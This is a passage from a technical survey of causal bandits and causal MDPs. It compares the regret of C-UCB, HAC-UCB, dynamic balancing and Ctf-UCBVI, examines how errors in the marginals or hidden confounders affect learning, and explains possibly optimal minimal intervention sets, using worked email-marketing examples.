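Bareinboim and colleagues tested a different causal version of UCBVI, called Ctf-UCBVI, in a simulated MDP with ten steps per episode and hidden common causes. Before acting, the agent notes which action it was inclined to take, because the inclination can carry information about the hidden cause. Ordinary UCBVI ignores the inclination, and its regret grew in proportion to T, while the average loss per step of Ctf-UCBVI shrank over time. The improvement comes from using this extra information, not from having fewer parent values than interventions.

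A more applied study, *Learning by Doing* (2024), dealt with clearing alarms in a technical system, where unnecessary interventions are risky. The agent learned the causal structure as it acted and used it to narrow its choice of actions. It reached a higher reward in fewer rounds than the same reinforcement-learning algorithms without this addition, made fewer interventions and had fewer alarms on average.

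## What the agent must know about the effects of its interventions

In the simulations by Lu and colleagues, the causal learners started with the exact marginals P(z|s,a). Outside a simulation, someone has to obtain these numbers, and they will contain errors.

### An agent without the marginals

Liu and colleagues prove that an agent starting with no information about the marginals gains nothing in the worst case. For any such algorithm and any T ≥ A, there is a causal bandit in which screening off holds and regret is at least of order √(AT). The theorem covers even algorithms that know which variables are the parents, observe their values and estimate the marginals along the way.

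The proof can be told with 64 emails, 10,000 customers and one parent, the customer's interest. Interested customers buy with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. The agent may know both figures. It faces one of two situations:

| | Email 1 interests | Email X interests | Every other email interests | Best email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 50.4% | 50% | 50% | Email 1 |
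| Second situation | 50.4% | 50.8% | 50% | Email X |

In the first situation, at least one of the 63 emails other than Email 1 gets no more than 159 trials on average. Call this one Email X. After 159 trials, the observed share of interested customers is typically off by about four percentage points, so the agent can't detect a difference of 0.8 points. It therefore behaves almost identically in both situations, and loses sales in the second if it mostly sends Email 1 or in the first if it doesn't.

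In this example, the best email leads by only 0.002 purchases per customer. The proof makes this lead proportional to √(A/T), the largest difference that the agent can't reliably detect in T steps, so the loss over those steps is of order √(AT). The constant is tiny, and the proof guarantees a loss of only 2.4 purchases here. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows but says little about its size.

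The purchase probabilities are the same in both situations, so knowing them doesn't help. The table gives the worst-case growth of regret in a causal bandit for each kind of prior knowledge, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming Z is no larger than A.

| Marginals | Rewards R(z) | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 0 |
| Known | Unknown | √(ZT) |
| Unknown | Known | √(AT) |
| Unknown | Unknown | √(AT) |

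The earlier lower bound, from the 2019 bandit paper by Lu and colleagues, does not cover algorithms that use causal structure. Their example has N two-valued variables, only one of which affects the reward. Each variable can be set to either value or left alone, so there are 3^N interventions. They prove that standard UCB has regret of at least order √(3^N) × T^(1/2−η) for any η > 0, slightly below √(AT). Their argument also covers standard Thompson sampling and similar methods. An algorithm that observed the parents and learned the marginals might still have done better, but Liu and colleagues rule this out and remove the η.

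A causal bandit is a causal MDP with one state and one step, so the impossibility result also applies to causal MDPs. Without information about the marginals, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(AT) on every causal MDP. The lower bound grows with more states and steps. In the hard MDPs of Domingues and colleagues, an agent that doesn't know the marginals faces the full Ω(√(HSAT)) lower bound, even if it knows exactly how the single binary parent affects the next state.

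### How accurate the marginals must be

The marginals don't have to be exact. For each action, Bilodeau and colleagues measure the error by adding up the absolute differences between the supplied and true probabilities. The marginals are ε-close if this sum is at most ε for every action. If an email interests 50% of customers and the agent believes 52%, the sum is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, because the probability of no interest is also off by 0.02.

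With ε-close marginals, the regret bound for C-UCB increases by

$$2\varepsilon\left(1+\sqrt{\log T}\right)T$$

This term grows slightly faster than T, while the rest of the bound grows like √T, so an error that adds little to the bound in a short task can make up most of it in a long one. The next table uses Z = 8 and A = 64, and its figures are again worst-case guarantees. The UCB bound in the first row exceeds T, the largest possible loss.

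| Steps T | C-UCB, exact marginals | Extra if ε = 0.01 | Extra if ε = 0.05 | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,500 | 800 | 4,000 | 13,900 |
| 100,000 | 23,400 | 8,800 | 43,900 | 48,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 82,600 | 94,300 | 471,700 | 168,300 |

At ε = 0.05, C-UCB's bound is already worse than UCB's after 100,000 steps. At ε = 0.01, it becomes worse after about a million steps.

The extra regret never stops accumulating because C-UCB doesn't check the marginals against its results. Suppose Email 1 interests 52% of customers and Email 2 interests 50%, but the agent has the two figures swapped. Interested customers buy with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. Once the agent has learned these probabilities, it sends Email 2 every time and loses 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 purchases per email on average. More data can't correct the mistake because they only confirm that interested customers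 buy more, which is the agent's reason for preferring Email 2.

Over 10,000 emails, this means about 160 fewer purchases, whereas the formula allows for 3,200 fewer. One reason for the gap is the factor 1 + √log T, the highest upper confidence bound a parent assignment can have in this version of C-UCB (a reward of 1 plus a bonus of √log T). No average reward can exceed 1, so the agent could cap these bounds at 1. An error of ε in the marginals would then change an intervention's score by at most ε/2. The comparison between two interventions would be off by at most ε, so the extra regret would be at most εT. At ε = 0.05 and T = 10,000, that is 500 instead of 4,000.

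To keep the √(ZT) rate, up to logarithmic factors, ε must be at most about √(Z/T). With Z = 8, this limit is 0.028 for T = 10,000 steps and 0.0028 for a million steps.

Liu and colleagues show that the benefit disappears when ε reaches the order of √(A/T). The marginals are then too imprecise to distinguish the two situations in the proof, and regret can again be of order √(AT). Between these two levels, causal knowledge still helps, but less. With 64 interventions and 10,000 steps, this range is narrow, from 0.028 to 0.08 if we ignore constants. In the earlier example with ten three-valued features, Z is 27 and A is 59,049, so at a million steps the range runs from 0.005 to 0.24. Rough marginals are therefore most useful when there are very many interventions.

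The extra regret also depends on the algorithm. Phased elimination, the linear-bandit method, does not use the parent values that the agent observes. It has other advantages, but its extra regret contains an additional factor of √d, where d is the dimension of the space that the marginals span.

Lu and colleagues (2022) leave the sensitivity of C-UCBVI to errors in the marginals for future work, but their proof suggests a simple bound. Each q lies between 0 and H, so an error of ε in the marginals changes a score by at most εH/2. Over an episode of H steps, the agent's optimistic value can therefore be too low for the best policy by at most εH²/2, and too high for its own policy by the same amount. Together, these errors add at most εH² to the regret per episode, or εHT in total.

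In the running example, with H = 5 and T = 25,000, an error of 0.05 could add up to a loss of 6,250, a quarter of the largest possible loss. Longer episodes require more accurate marginals because each step's error also distorts the values the agent uses at earlier steps.

### Why learning the marginals first doesn't help

An agent could try each intervention repeatedly, count the parent values that follow, and then run C-UCB with the resulting estimates. The difficulty is the number of trials. To estimate a distribution over Z outcomes with a total error of ε takes on the order of Z/ε² observations. The error must be about √(Z/T) to keep the √(ZT) rate, and substituting this value gives

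$$\frac{Z}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{Z}{Z/T} = T$$

So the agent must try each intervention about as many times as the task has steps. With 64 emails, it would need about 640,000 trials to prepare for a task of 10,000 steps.

Settling for less accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If the agent tries each intervention n times, it can lose up to nA during the trials and about T√(Z/n) afterwards, leaving out constants and logarithms. The best choice of n makes the total of order (AZ)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). This is lower than √(AT) only if TZ² < A, in which case the agent doesn't have enough steps to try every intervention even once. (HAC-UCB, which a later section explains, does begin with a trial period, but only to catch large errors in the marginals.)

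The agent can pool rewards from different emails, but not the marginals. A trial of Email 1 gives no information about how many customers Email 2 interests, unless the agent knows of a connection between the two emails.

### Where marginals can come from

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the supplied marginals could be estimated from earlier data. For Z = 8 and an error of 0.05, the formula Z/ε² gives 3,200 trials per intervention, or about 205,000 for 64 interventions. If the marginals also differ between the eight states of the running example, the total is about 1.6 million. A company that has sent millions of emails may have this much data, but a hospital usually won't.

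These experiments don't have to record the reward or the next state. A clinic could measure how a treatment changes blood pressure within days, without waiting years to see who survives. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a similar case, in which the interventions are edits to a genome, the observed variables are gene expression levels and the outcome is a disease. If expression screens off the edit from the disease, a laboratory could in principle measure the edit's effect on expression separately. The same marginals would also work for several tasks with different rewards.

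The observations must come from the same conditions as the new task, though. If an email interested 50% of last year's customers and interests 52% of this year's, the error is already 0.04, however many customers the company observed.

Records of past decisions are less useful than experiments because whoever made the decisions may have had reasons that also affect the outcome. Suppose sales staff chose 20% of customers to receive a discount email, and 60% of those customers became interested. If everyone had received the email, at least 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of all customers would have been interested. The other 80% never received it, so without further assumptions the figure could be as high as 92%. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

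Bareinboim and colleagues derive bounds of this sort for sequences of decisions. Narrow bounds can exclude some interventions, but C-UCBVI requires a single probability for each parent assignment. The records determine these probabilities if they include everything that influenced both the staff's choice and the customer's interest.

**Simulators.** A simulator can produce as many trials as the agent wants, so the agent can make random error as small as it needs. An error of 0.001 with Z = 8 takes about eight million runs per intervention, which is feasible if each run takes little compute. The simulator only has to model the step from the intervention to the parents. But extra runs can't correct a mistake in the model. If 70% of simulated customers become interested and the true share is 65%, ε is at least 0.1.

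**Known mechanisms.** The most reliable marginals come from a process that people designed, such as the random draw from a pool of emails in the Adobe example. Counting the emails in the pool gives the probabilities without experiments, but only if the draw is random. If an employee starts skipping emails with long subject lines, the counts no longer give the right probabilities.

**Structure shared between interventions.** The lower bound of Liu and colleagues relies on marginals that follow no pattern, so the agent has to learn each one separately. A causal graph of the earlier part of the process can rule this out. For example, if the agent knows that each parent depends on only one feature, it can combine all emails with the same sending time, whatever their product and purpose, to learn how sending time affects the parent that depends on it.

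Suppose p parents each depend on one known feature with ℓ values, and are independent of each other given the features. The agent then needs to learn only pℓ distributions, each for a single parent. If it is optimistic about these as well as about the rewards, its regret should be of order p√(ℓT) + √(ZT) by the usual counting argument, up to logarithmic factors.

With three binary parents and three four-valued features, the factor multiplying √T is 3√4 + √8 ≈ 8.8, slightly more than the √64 = 8 of a learner that ignores the causal structure. With three three-valued parents and ten three-valued features, the factor is 3√3 + √27 ≈ 10.4, compared with √59,049 = 243 for the learner that ignores the structure. The agent therefore doesn't need the marginals when there are many features, as long as it knows which features affect which parents and each parent depends on only a few of them.

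### Learning the marginals and the rewards together

Two papers from 2026 deal with one-step problems in which the agent starts without the marginals. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (Abouei, Shahverdikondori et al., 2026) studies an agent that must find the best action with a chosen level of confidence in as few trials as possible. In the paper's example, the agent chooses among doctors, each with an unknown tendency to prescribe certain treatments, and must find the one who achieves the best results. The treatment is the only parent of the patient's outcome.

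The algorithm repeatedly works out which doctors to consult to distinguish the current favourite from its closest rivals, accounting for uncertainty about what each doctor prescribes and how well each treatment works. It stops when the evidence for the favourite is strong enough. As the permitted probability of error approaches zero, the number of trials matches the lowest possible for that problem. Reaching this minimum requires solving a generally hard optimisation problem, so the paper also gives a simpler approximation. In the experiments, using the observed treatments reduced the number of trials even though the marginals were unknown.

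This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the agent still needs some trials of each email, so the regret can still grow like √A. But it can need fewer trials. Suppose interested customers buy with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, and an email interests half of customers. A single purchase decision has a variance of 0.25. Once the agent has learned the two probabilities from all emails together, it can score each customer as 0.6 or 0.4 according to their interest, and these scores have a variance of 0.01. It then needs 1/25 as many trials to judge an email equally well. In the example from the lower-bound proof, where the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, it needs a quarter as many. If interest completely determined the purchase, it would need just as many trials as before.

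Abouei and colleagues count trials rather than regret, so a trial of a terrible action counts the same as a trial of a good one. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) measures regret. Its agent knows the whole causal graph, which has no hidden common causes, but none of the probabilities. The agent observes all the variables and keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each variable's conditional probability table, P(variable | its parents). A single observation can update several tables, and each table can affect the predictions for many interventions.

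Elahi and colleagues test two ways of choosing an intervention. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of tables and takes the intervention that is best under it. Information-directed sampling weighs an intervention's expected loss against how much its result would reveal about which intervention is best. In simulations, both methods had lower regret than causal and non-causal alternatives. Their regret guarantees still depend on the number of actions in the worst case, because the model includes ordinary bandits with unrelated actions. Elahi and colleagues note that better guarantees would need further assumptions about how much information the interventions share.

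For causal MDPs with several steps, Lu and colleagues (2022) left to future work the problem of learning the causal quantities and the MDP simultaneously, with lower regret than a learner that ignores the causal structure. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have achieved this with a regret guarantee. The lower bound implies that no algorithm can do this for every causal MDP, so an algorithm would have to assume some pattern in the marginals, for instance that each parent depends on the state and only one feature.

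## When actions have effects outside the observed parents

Exact marginals are useful only if an action's whole effect passes through the parents. C-UCBVI assumes that the agent observes the parents' values and that those values screen off the action from the reward and the next state. If either assumption fails, the agent can become more certain of a wrong answer as it collects data.

### The conditionally benign property

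Bilodeau and colleagues call a bandit conditionally benign if the parent values z screen off the action from the reward y:

$$P(y|z,a) = p(y|z) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

An unobserved parent usually breaks this property, and so does a poor measurement of a parent. Suppose interest is the only parent of a purchase, but the company sees only clicks. Interested customers click 90% of the time and the others 10%. Email 1 interests 80% of customers and Email 2 interests 20%. Of the customers who click on Email 1, 97% are interested, compared with 69% for Email 2. The email therefore still matters when the click is known. (Here the error is harmless, because the email with more clicks is also the one that interests more customers.)

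On a causal graph, the corresponding test is d-separation. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. The values z block a path if one of their variables lies on it, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. A path where two arrows meet head to head is already blocked, but knowing the variable where they meet, or one of its effects, can open it. If every path between the action and the reward is blocked given z, then z d-separates them.

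Bilodeau and colleagues' four example graphs all contain the path from action to parent to reward, but differ in what else they include.

| Graph | Additional arrows | Does screening off hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mediator | None | Yes |
| Direct effect | Action → reward | Not in general |
| Hidden cause of action and reward | Hidden cause → action and reward | Yes, if the agent always sets the action itself |
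| Hidden cause of parent and reward | Hidden cause → parent and reward | Not in general |

The third graph depends on whether the agent can do nothing and let events take their usual course. Suppose half of customers have money to spend. The sales staff can tell who they are, and send them Email 1 and everyone else Email 2. Interested customers buy with probability 0.8 if they have money and 0.2 if they don't. If the agent picks the email, half of the interested customers have money, so 50% of interested customers buy, whichever email they got. If the agent leaves the choice to the staff, 80% of the interested customers have money, so 68% of interested customers buy, even though the parent value is the same.

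The third graph is conditionally benign if the agent cannot leave the choice to the staff. It then satisfies the front-door criterion, a standard test in causal inference. The criterion requires that every directed path from the action to the reward passes through z, that no unblocked path connects the action and z through an arrow into the action, and that the action blocks every path between z and the reward that starts with an arrow into z. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this criterion guarantees screening off for an agent that always sets the action.

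In the general causal MDP, the agent can set some features and leave others alone. A feature left alone keeps its usual causes, and if it shares a hidden cause with the reward, that cause can create the same problem as the sales staff.

### How C-UCB settles on the worse action

C-UCB scores an action by averaging over parent values, using pooled data from all actions. Bilodeau and colleagues show how badly this can fail by constructing a bandit in which an action affects the reward directly. The following example presents their numbers as a choice between two emails.

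| | Email 1 | Email 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of interest | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| Chance of purchase if interested | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Chance of purchase if not interested | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Overall chance of purchase | 0.667 | 0.625 |

Email 1 is better by 1/24 (about 0.042) purchases per customer. C-UCB is given the exact chances of interest, but it keeps only one purchase rate for interested customers and one for the rest. The next table shows the estimates it would produce from a large amount of data, when the bonuses are negligible.

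| Emails sent so far | Purchase rate, interested | Purchase rate, not interested | Score of Email 1 | Score of Email 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Email 1 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.744 | 0.222 | 0.613 | 0.678 |
| Only Email 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.583 | 0.625 |

Email 2 scores higher in every row. Interested customers buy more often than the others under both emails, so the email that interests more people scores higher with any mixture of the data. Once the agent settles on Email 2, it predicts a purchase rate of 0.625 and observes the same rate. The agent's error is in its score for Email 1, which it no longer sends.

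Over a million emails, this loses about 41,700 purchases. UCB, which keeps a separate average for each email, would with high probability send the worse one at most about 32,000 times and lose about 1,300 purchases.

The theorem generalizes the example to any number of parent assignments and any number of actions greater than one. In each case, there is a bandit on which C-UCB loses at least 1/120 per step in the long run, even with exact marginals and for any choice of bonus. A similar argument covers C-TS and C-UCB-2. Liu and colleagues show that a version of phased elimination also has linear regret on some bandits.

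A weak direct effect adds a limited amount of regret. Suppose that, for the same z, expected rewards under different actions never differ by more than η. Each score is then off by at most η, apart from random error, and the extra regret should be at most 2ηT. With Z = 8 and T = 10,000, the extra regret stays below √(ZT) ≈ 283 if η is below about 0.014. A longer task requires a smaller η, just as it requires smaller errors in the marginals.

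### A hidden common cause can mislead the agent too

Regret can be linear even without a direct effect. Suppose the parent is whether a customer opens a discount page, and half of customers are keen on the product. Keen customers buy with probability 0.8 and the others with 0.2. The conditions on the page put people off, so opening it lowers both probabilities by 0.1.

With Email 1, 80% of keen customers and 20% of the others open the page, while Email 2 raises these figures to 90% and 50%. Email 2 sends more people to an off-putting page, so its purchase rate is 0.43, compared with 0.45 for Email 1.

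But most customers who open the page are keen, so they buy more often than those who don't open it. In data from Email 1, the purchase rates are 0.58 for customers who open the page and 0.32 for those who don't. In data from Email 2, they are 0.49 and 0.30. C-UCB treats this difference as an effect of the page and permanently favors Email 2.

This is again the difference between seeing and doing. The agent runs its own experiments, but it chooses only the email and observes whether the customer opens the page.

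### HAC-UCB: switching when the averages disagree

The evidence against C-UCB's score for Email 1 would be easy to find in a separate record of that email's purchases. HAC-UCB, the algorithm that Bilodeau and colleagues propose, keeps such records and compares them with the causal scores:

1. It tries every action about 4√T/A times and estimates the marginals. If the supplied marginals are too far from these estimates for any action, it uses the estimates instead.
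2. It tries every action about √T/A more times.
3. Before every later step, it compares each action's ordinary upper confidence bound with its C-UCB score. If they agree within a tolerance for all actions, it follows C-UCB.
4. If they ever disagree by more than the tolerance, it switches to UCB and never switches back.

If screening off holds and the supplied marginals are accurate, the test is unlikely to cause a switch. The regret is then at most of order √(ZT), up to logarithms, as with C-UCB. In all other cases it is at most of order

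$$\sqrt{AZ}\;T^{3/4}$$

This bound holds without assumptions about the causal structure or the marginals, but only for T ≥ 25A². The exponent 3/4 comes from the test's tolerance. After 4√T/A trials per action, the estimated marginals can be off by about √(AZ)/T^{1/4}, so the test must allow disagreements that large. An undetected loss of this size per step adds up to √(AZ) × T^{3/4} over T steps.

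In the example with two emails, the true purchase rate of Email 1 is 0.667 and C-UCB's score for it is 0.583, a disagreement of 0.083. For T = 1,000,000, the part of the tolerance that covers errors in the marginals is already 0.235, so HAC-UCB would almost certainly never switch and would have about as much regret as C-UCB. The task would have to last about 400 million emails before the test could detect this disagreement. With its constants included, the proven regret bound drops below T only after about 100 billion steps.

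Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in this example, HAC-UCB switches after about √T log T steps and has total regret of order √(AT log T). For sufficiently long tasks, this is much lower than T^{3/4}.

The paper also reports simulations of HAC-UCB with exact marginals, averaged over 300 runs for each task length. In the first, where screening off held, HAC-UCB's regret curve overlapped with that of C-UCB. In the second, where it failed, C-UCB and C-UCB-2 had linear regret, while HAC-UCB switched to UCB and had sublinear regret, though more than UCB alone. The second simulation uses the same construction as the two-email example, but the paper doesn't list its probabilities, which matter because a larger disagreement would be easier to detect.

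The simulations included Corral, an older general method for combining bandit algorithms. It avoided linear regret when screening off failed, but it did worse than UCB when screening off held. Its theory requires the algorithms it combines to remain stable when it reweights their observations, but C-UCB is not stable in this sense.

### Why protection has a price

Ideally, an agent would have regret of order √(ZT) if screening off holds and √(AT) if it doesn't, without knowing in advance which is the case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this, even with exact marginals. Liu and colleagues extend the proof to a trade-off. If R₁ is the regret that an algorithm guarantees when screening off holds, and R₂ is its guarantee for all bandits, then

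$$R_1 \times R_2 \;\ge\; c\,A\,T$$

for some constant c, unless R₂ is itself of order T.

To guarantee a regret of at most R₂ in every bandit, an agent must detect any email whose direct effect makes it better than the current favourite by more than about R₂/T, because missing such an email would add more than R₂ of regret over T steps. The agent can't learn about a direct effect from the marginals or the data on other emails, so it has to try each email itself. Detecting an advantage of R₂/T takes about (T/R₂)² trials, which add regret when the email being tried is worse than the favourite.

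If screening off holds after all, these trials are wasted. In the hard case, every other email is worse than the favourite by about R₂/T, so the total cost is

$$A \times \left(\frac{T}{R_2}\right)^2 \times \frac{R_2}{T} = \frac{AT}{R_2}$$

With A = 64, Z = 8 and T = 10,000, AT is 640,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent can choose among guarantees such as these:

| Regret if screening off holds | Regret in the worst case |
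|---|---|
| 283 | 2,263 |
| 400 | 1,600 |
| 800 | 800 |

The first row has the full causal rate, √(ZT) = 283, but its worst case is √(A/Z) ≈ 2.8 times the standard rate of 800. The last row has the standard rate in the worst case but no improvement from causal knowledge.

This tradeoff gets worse as the number of interventions grows. In the earlier example with ten three-valued features, A is 59,049 and Z is 27. Over a million steps, the causal rate is about 5,200, and the matching worst case would be about 11 million, which is more than the largest possible loss. An agent that achieves the causal rate therefore has no useful worst-case protection. Useful protection would require accepting regret at least on the order of A = 59,049, or roughly one trial per intervention. Causal knowledge can reduce regret the most when there are very many interventions, but checking that knowledge also adds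 the most regret in that case.

### Dynamic balancing

HAC-UCB falls short of the best possible trade-off curve. For A = 64, Z = 8 and T = 10,000, its worst-case regret bound, ignoring constants, is about 22,600, more than twice the number of steps. Liu and colleagues reach every point on the curve, up to logarithmic factors, using dynamic balancing, a general method for choosing between learners that Cutkosky and colleagues introduced in 2021.

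The method runs C-UCB and UCB side by side. Each learner comes with a promised regret, which is roughly √(Zn) for C-UCB and √(An) for UCB after n turns. At every step:

1. The method gives the turn to whichever active learner has the smaller promised regret so far.
2. That learner chooses the action and updates its estimates.
3. The method compares the learners' average rewards. If one learner's average is too low to be consistent with its promise, the method suspends it. A suspended learner can return if a later comparison is more favorable.

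With Z = 8 and A = 64, and ignoring logarithms and tuning parameters, the two regret bounds are equal when C-UCB has had eight times as many turns as UCB. After 9,000 steps, C-UCB has had 8,000 turns and UCB 1,000, and each has a regret bound of about 253. If screening off holds, the total regret bound is about 506, less than twice the bound of 268 for C-UCB on its own.

If screening off fails, C-UCB's guarantee may be false, and the method can only check it by comparing C-UCB with UCB. After 1,000 turns, UCB's average reward may be 0.25 below the best possible, and C-UCB's guarantee allows its average to be another 0.03 lower. C-UCB can therefore lose up to 0.28 per turn without failing this check, or about 2,300 over its 8,000 turns, which is close to the worst case in the table.

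Dynamic balancing does better than HAC-UCB because it keeps giving UCB turns throughout, so its comparison of UCB with C-UCB keeps improving. HAC-UCB follows C-UCB alone until its test fails, and by then most of the loss may have happened. Dynamic balancing also has no minimum task length such as T ≥ 25A². It uses only rewards to compare the algorithms, so its worst-case guarantee covers bad marginals as well as missing parents. Liu and colleagues still call for algorithms that are easier to implement, and suggest studying intermediate cases where screening off nearly holds. Their lower bound allows direct effects of any size, so a known limit on that size might reduce the regret added by protecting against them.

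### From bandits to several steps

Bilodeau et al. and Liu et al. prove their results only for bandits, but the negative results carry over to problems with several steps because a bandit is a special case. The two-email example can also be adapted to known rewards, which C-UCBVI assumes. In this version, the email affects whether the customer is loyal at the second step, the purchase probabilities from the table become the probabilities of loyalty, and only loyal customers bring a reward. C-UCBVI would pool the data on loyalty across emails, settle on Email 2 and lose 1/24 per episode.

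The positive results don't automatically carry over to causal MDPs, and no one appears to have proved a bound like HAC-UCB's, or the full trade-off curve, for them. Dynamic balancing was designed for reinforcement learning as well as bandits, so using it to run C-UCBVI and UCBVI side by side is the obvious approach to try.

The earlier suggestion to use the lower of the two algorithms' optimistic values takes less computation, but it gives no protection if the causal assumptions fail. In the two-email example, the causal score of Email 1 is too low, so taking the lower value selects the wrong one.

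### Hidden common causes over several steps

A hidden cause doesn't necessarily harm a learner that ignores the parents. Azizi, Boeken and colleagues, in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders*, consider a hidden cause that takes a fresh, independent value at every step and influences the reward and the next state. They prove that an agent choosing its own actions still faces an ordinary MDP. Its transition probabilities are averages over the hidden cause:

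$$P(s'|s,do(a)) = \sum_u P(s'|s,a,u)\,P(u)$$

UCBVI can learn these averages by trying actions, and its usual guarantee holds. C-UCBVI may still fail in the same problem if the hidden cause also influences a parent, as keenness does in the discount example. If the hidden cause persists from one step to the next, as a customer's income does, even UCBVI loses its guarantee, because the current state no longer contains everything relevant from the past, so the best policy may depend on the whole history.

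Bareinboim and colleagues go further and try to exploit the hidden cause. In their example, a shop manager decides each day whether to restock. One decision earns a profit with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better decision depends on the inventory and on a hidden factor, which takes its usual value on 90% of days. The same factor influences the manager, who always leans towards the wrong decision.

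| Policy | Expected profit per day |
|---|---|
| Let the manager decide | 0.10 |
| Best policy based on the inventory alone | 0.82 |
| Do the opposite of what the manager intends | 0.90 |

A policy based on the inventory picks the better decision on 90% of days, for an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The manager's intention reveals the hidden factor, so a policy that uses it can pick the better decision every day.

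Ctf-UCBVI, a version of UCBVI, learns such policies by recording the intended action at each step before anyone carries it out. It in effect treats the intended action as part of the state, counting visits for each combination of state, intended action and actual action. Otherwise, it plans and adds bonuses as UCBVI does.

Bareinboim and colleagues also change the benchmark, measuring regret against the best policy that uses both the state and the intention. This policy is never worse than the best one based on the state alone, and the two are equally good if there are no hidden common causes. In the shop, the difference is 0.08 per day, so a learner that ignores the intention has a regret of at least 4,000 over 5,000 episodes of ten days, even if it follows the best inventory policy from the first day. UCBVI's regret in their simulation is therefore linear against this benchmark, but it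 still grows like √T against the best policy based on the inventory alone.

The paper states a regret bound of order H√(SAT) for Ctf-UCBVI, ignoring logarithmic factors and with T counting steps, but a factor of √A seems to be missing. The enlarged problem has SA states with A actions each, so the simple UCBVI bound would be HA√(ST), and the paper's theorem for the bandit version contains the full factor A. In the running example, the agent would have to learn 8 × 64 × 64 = 32,768 combinations instead of 512. Ctf-UCBVI uses causal knowledge to aim for a better policy, but it makes the problem of having many interventions worse.

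This approach also needs a person whose intentions contain information. A program that picks emails by calculating scores has no intentions for a hidden factor to influence, so a person has to stay involved. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore also study policies that are allowed to consult the person only part of the time. In the shop, asking the manager on 10% of days would raise expected profit from 0.82 to 0.828.

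When an action and its outcome have hidden common causes, records of other people's decisions only narrow the action's effect to a range, as in the earlier example of the discount email. Azizi and colleagues derive such ranges for transition probabilities. Each range's width is one minus the share of cases in which the recorded policy took that action. With 64 emails to choose from, the widths in any state add up to 63, so the average range covers 98% of the possible values.

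Records from several people with different habits can narrow the ranges, because the true value must lie in the range computed from each person's records. If one employee almost always sends Email 1 and another almost always sends Email 2, the ranges for both emails are narrow. Azizi and colleagues used such ranges to restrict the MDPs that PSRL can draw. In three small simulated problems, this lowered regret in the first episodes, and a second set of records lowered it further. But narrowing the ranges for all actions requires records from more distinct policies as the number of actions grows. A company with 64 emails would need records from about 64 employees, each of whom usually sends a different email.

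## Choosing which variables to intervene on

The causal MDP excludes parents that the agent can set, such as the sending time in the Adobe example. An agent that knows the causal graph and can set any variable in it has to decide which ones to set.

### Setting the parents directly

*Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) studies a bandit in which the agent can set any combination of variables except the reward. The agent knows the arrows in the graph and which variables share hidden common causes, but it doesn't know any probabilities.

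If the reward shares no hidden common cause with the variables that influence it, the agent should set all of the reward's parents. Any other useful intervention leaves at least one parent to vary, so its expected reward is an average over several assignments of parent values. That average cannot exceed the expected reward under the best assignment, which the agent can choose directly.

Suppose there are ten three-valued variables, and three of them are the parents. The agent can set each variable to one of three values or leave it alone, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 interventions. Only the 3³ = 27 assignments of the parents are worth trying. The agent doesn't need the marginals either, because it chooses the parent values instead of influencing their probabilities.

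With several steps, this leaves an ordinary MDP with Z actions, so refined UCBVI has regret of at most Õ(√(HSZT)) for large T.

### When setting more variables lowers the reward

Hidden common causes change which variables an agent should intervene on. Suppose a manager gives an employee an instruction, the employee sends a customer one of two product emails, and the customer buys or doesn't. The instruction affects the purchase only through the email. The agent can set the instruction to one of two values or leave it alone, and can do the same with the email, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 interventions.

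Half of customers want the first product and half want the second. The manager knows each customer's taste, tells the employee to send the matching email, and the customer buys. If the agent does nothing, its reward is therefore 1. If it sets the email or the instruction, the email matches the customer's taste only half the time, and the expected reward falls to 0.5. (Ctf-UCBVI would ask for the manager's intention and use it as information. Here the agent leaves the decision to the manager.)

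This is Lee and Bareinboim's smallest example, with a story added. In this graph, setting the email can be better than doing nothing, for example if one product appealed to everyone and the manager often recommended the other. But setting the instruction is never better than setting the email. An instruction from the agent carries no information about the customer's taste, so its expected reward is an average of the expected rewards from setting each email.

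The interventions worth trying depend on where the customer's taste enters the process:

| Taste influences | Worth trying | Interventions left, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the purchase | Set the email | 2 |
| The instruction and the purchase | Do nothing; set the email | 3 |
| The email and the purchase | Set the instruction; set the email | 4 |
| All three | Do nothing; set the instruction; set the email | 5 |

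Setting both variables is never necessary, because once the agent has set the email, the instruction has no effect.

### Possibly optimal minimal intervention sets

Lee and Bareinboim call the sets of variables in the middle column possibly optimal minimal intervention sets, or POMISs. A set is minimal if every variable in it still has a path of arrows to the reward after the agent has set the others. A minimal set is possibly optimal if, for some probabilities consistent with the graph, its best setting gives a higher expected reward than the best setting of every other minimal set. The empty set, which means doing nothing, can also be a POMIS.

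The procedure for finding one of these sets starts from the reward and builds a "territory":

1. Ignore variables that don't influence the reward, and put the reward in the territory.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden common cause with a member of the territory.
3. Add every variable that a member influences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The territory's border is the set of variables outside it that are parents of variables inside it, and this set is a POMIS. Hidden causes may make the variables inside the territory vary together in a way that the agent would disrupt by setting one of them.

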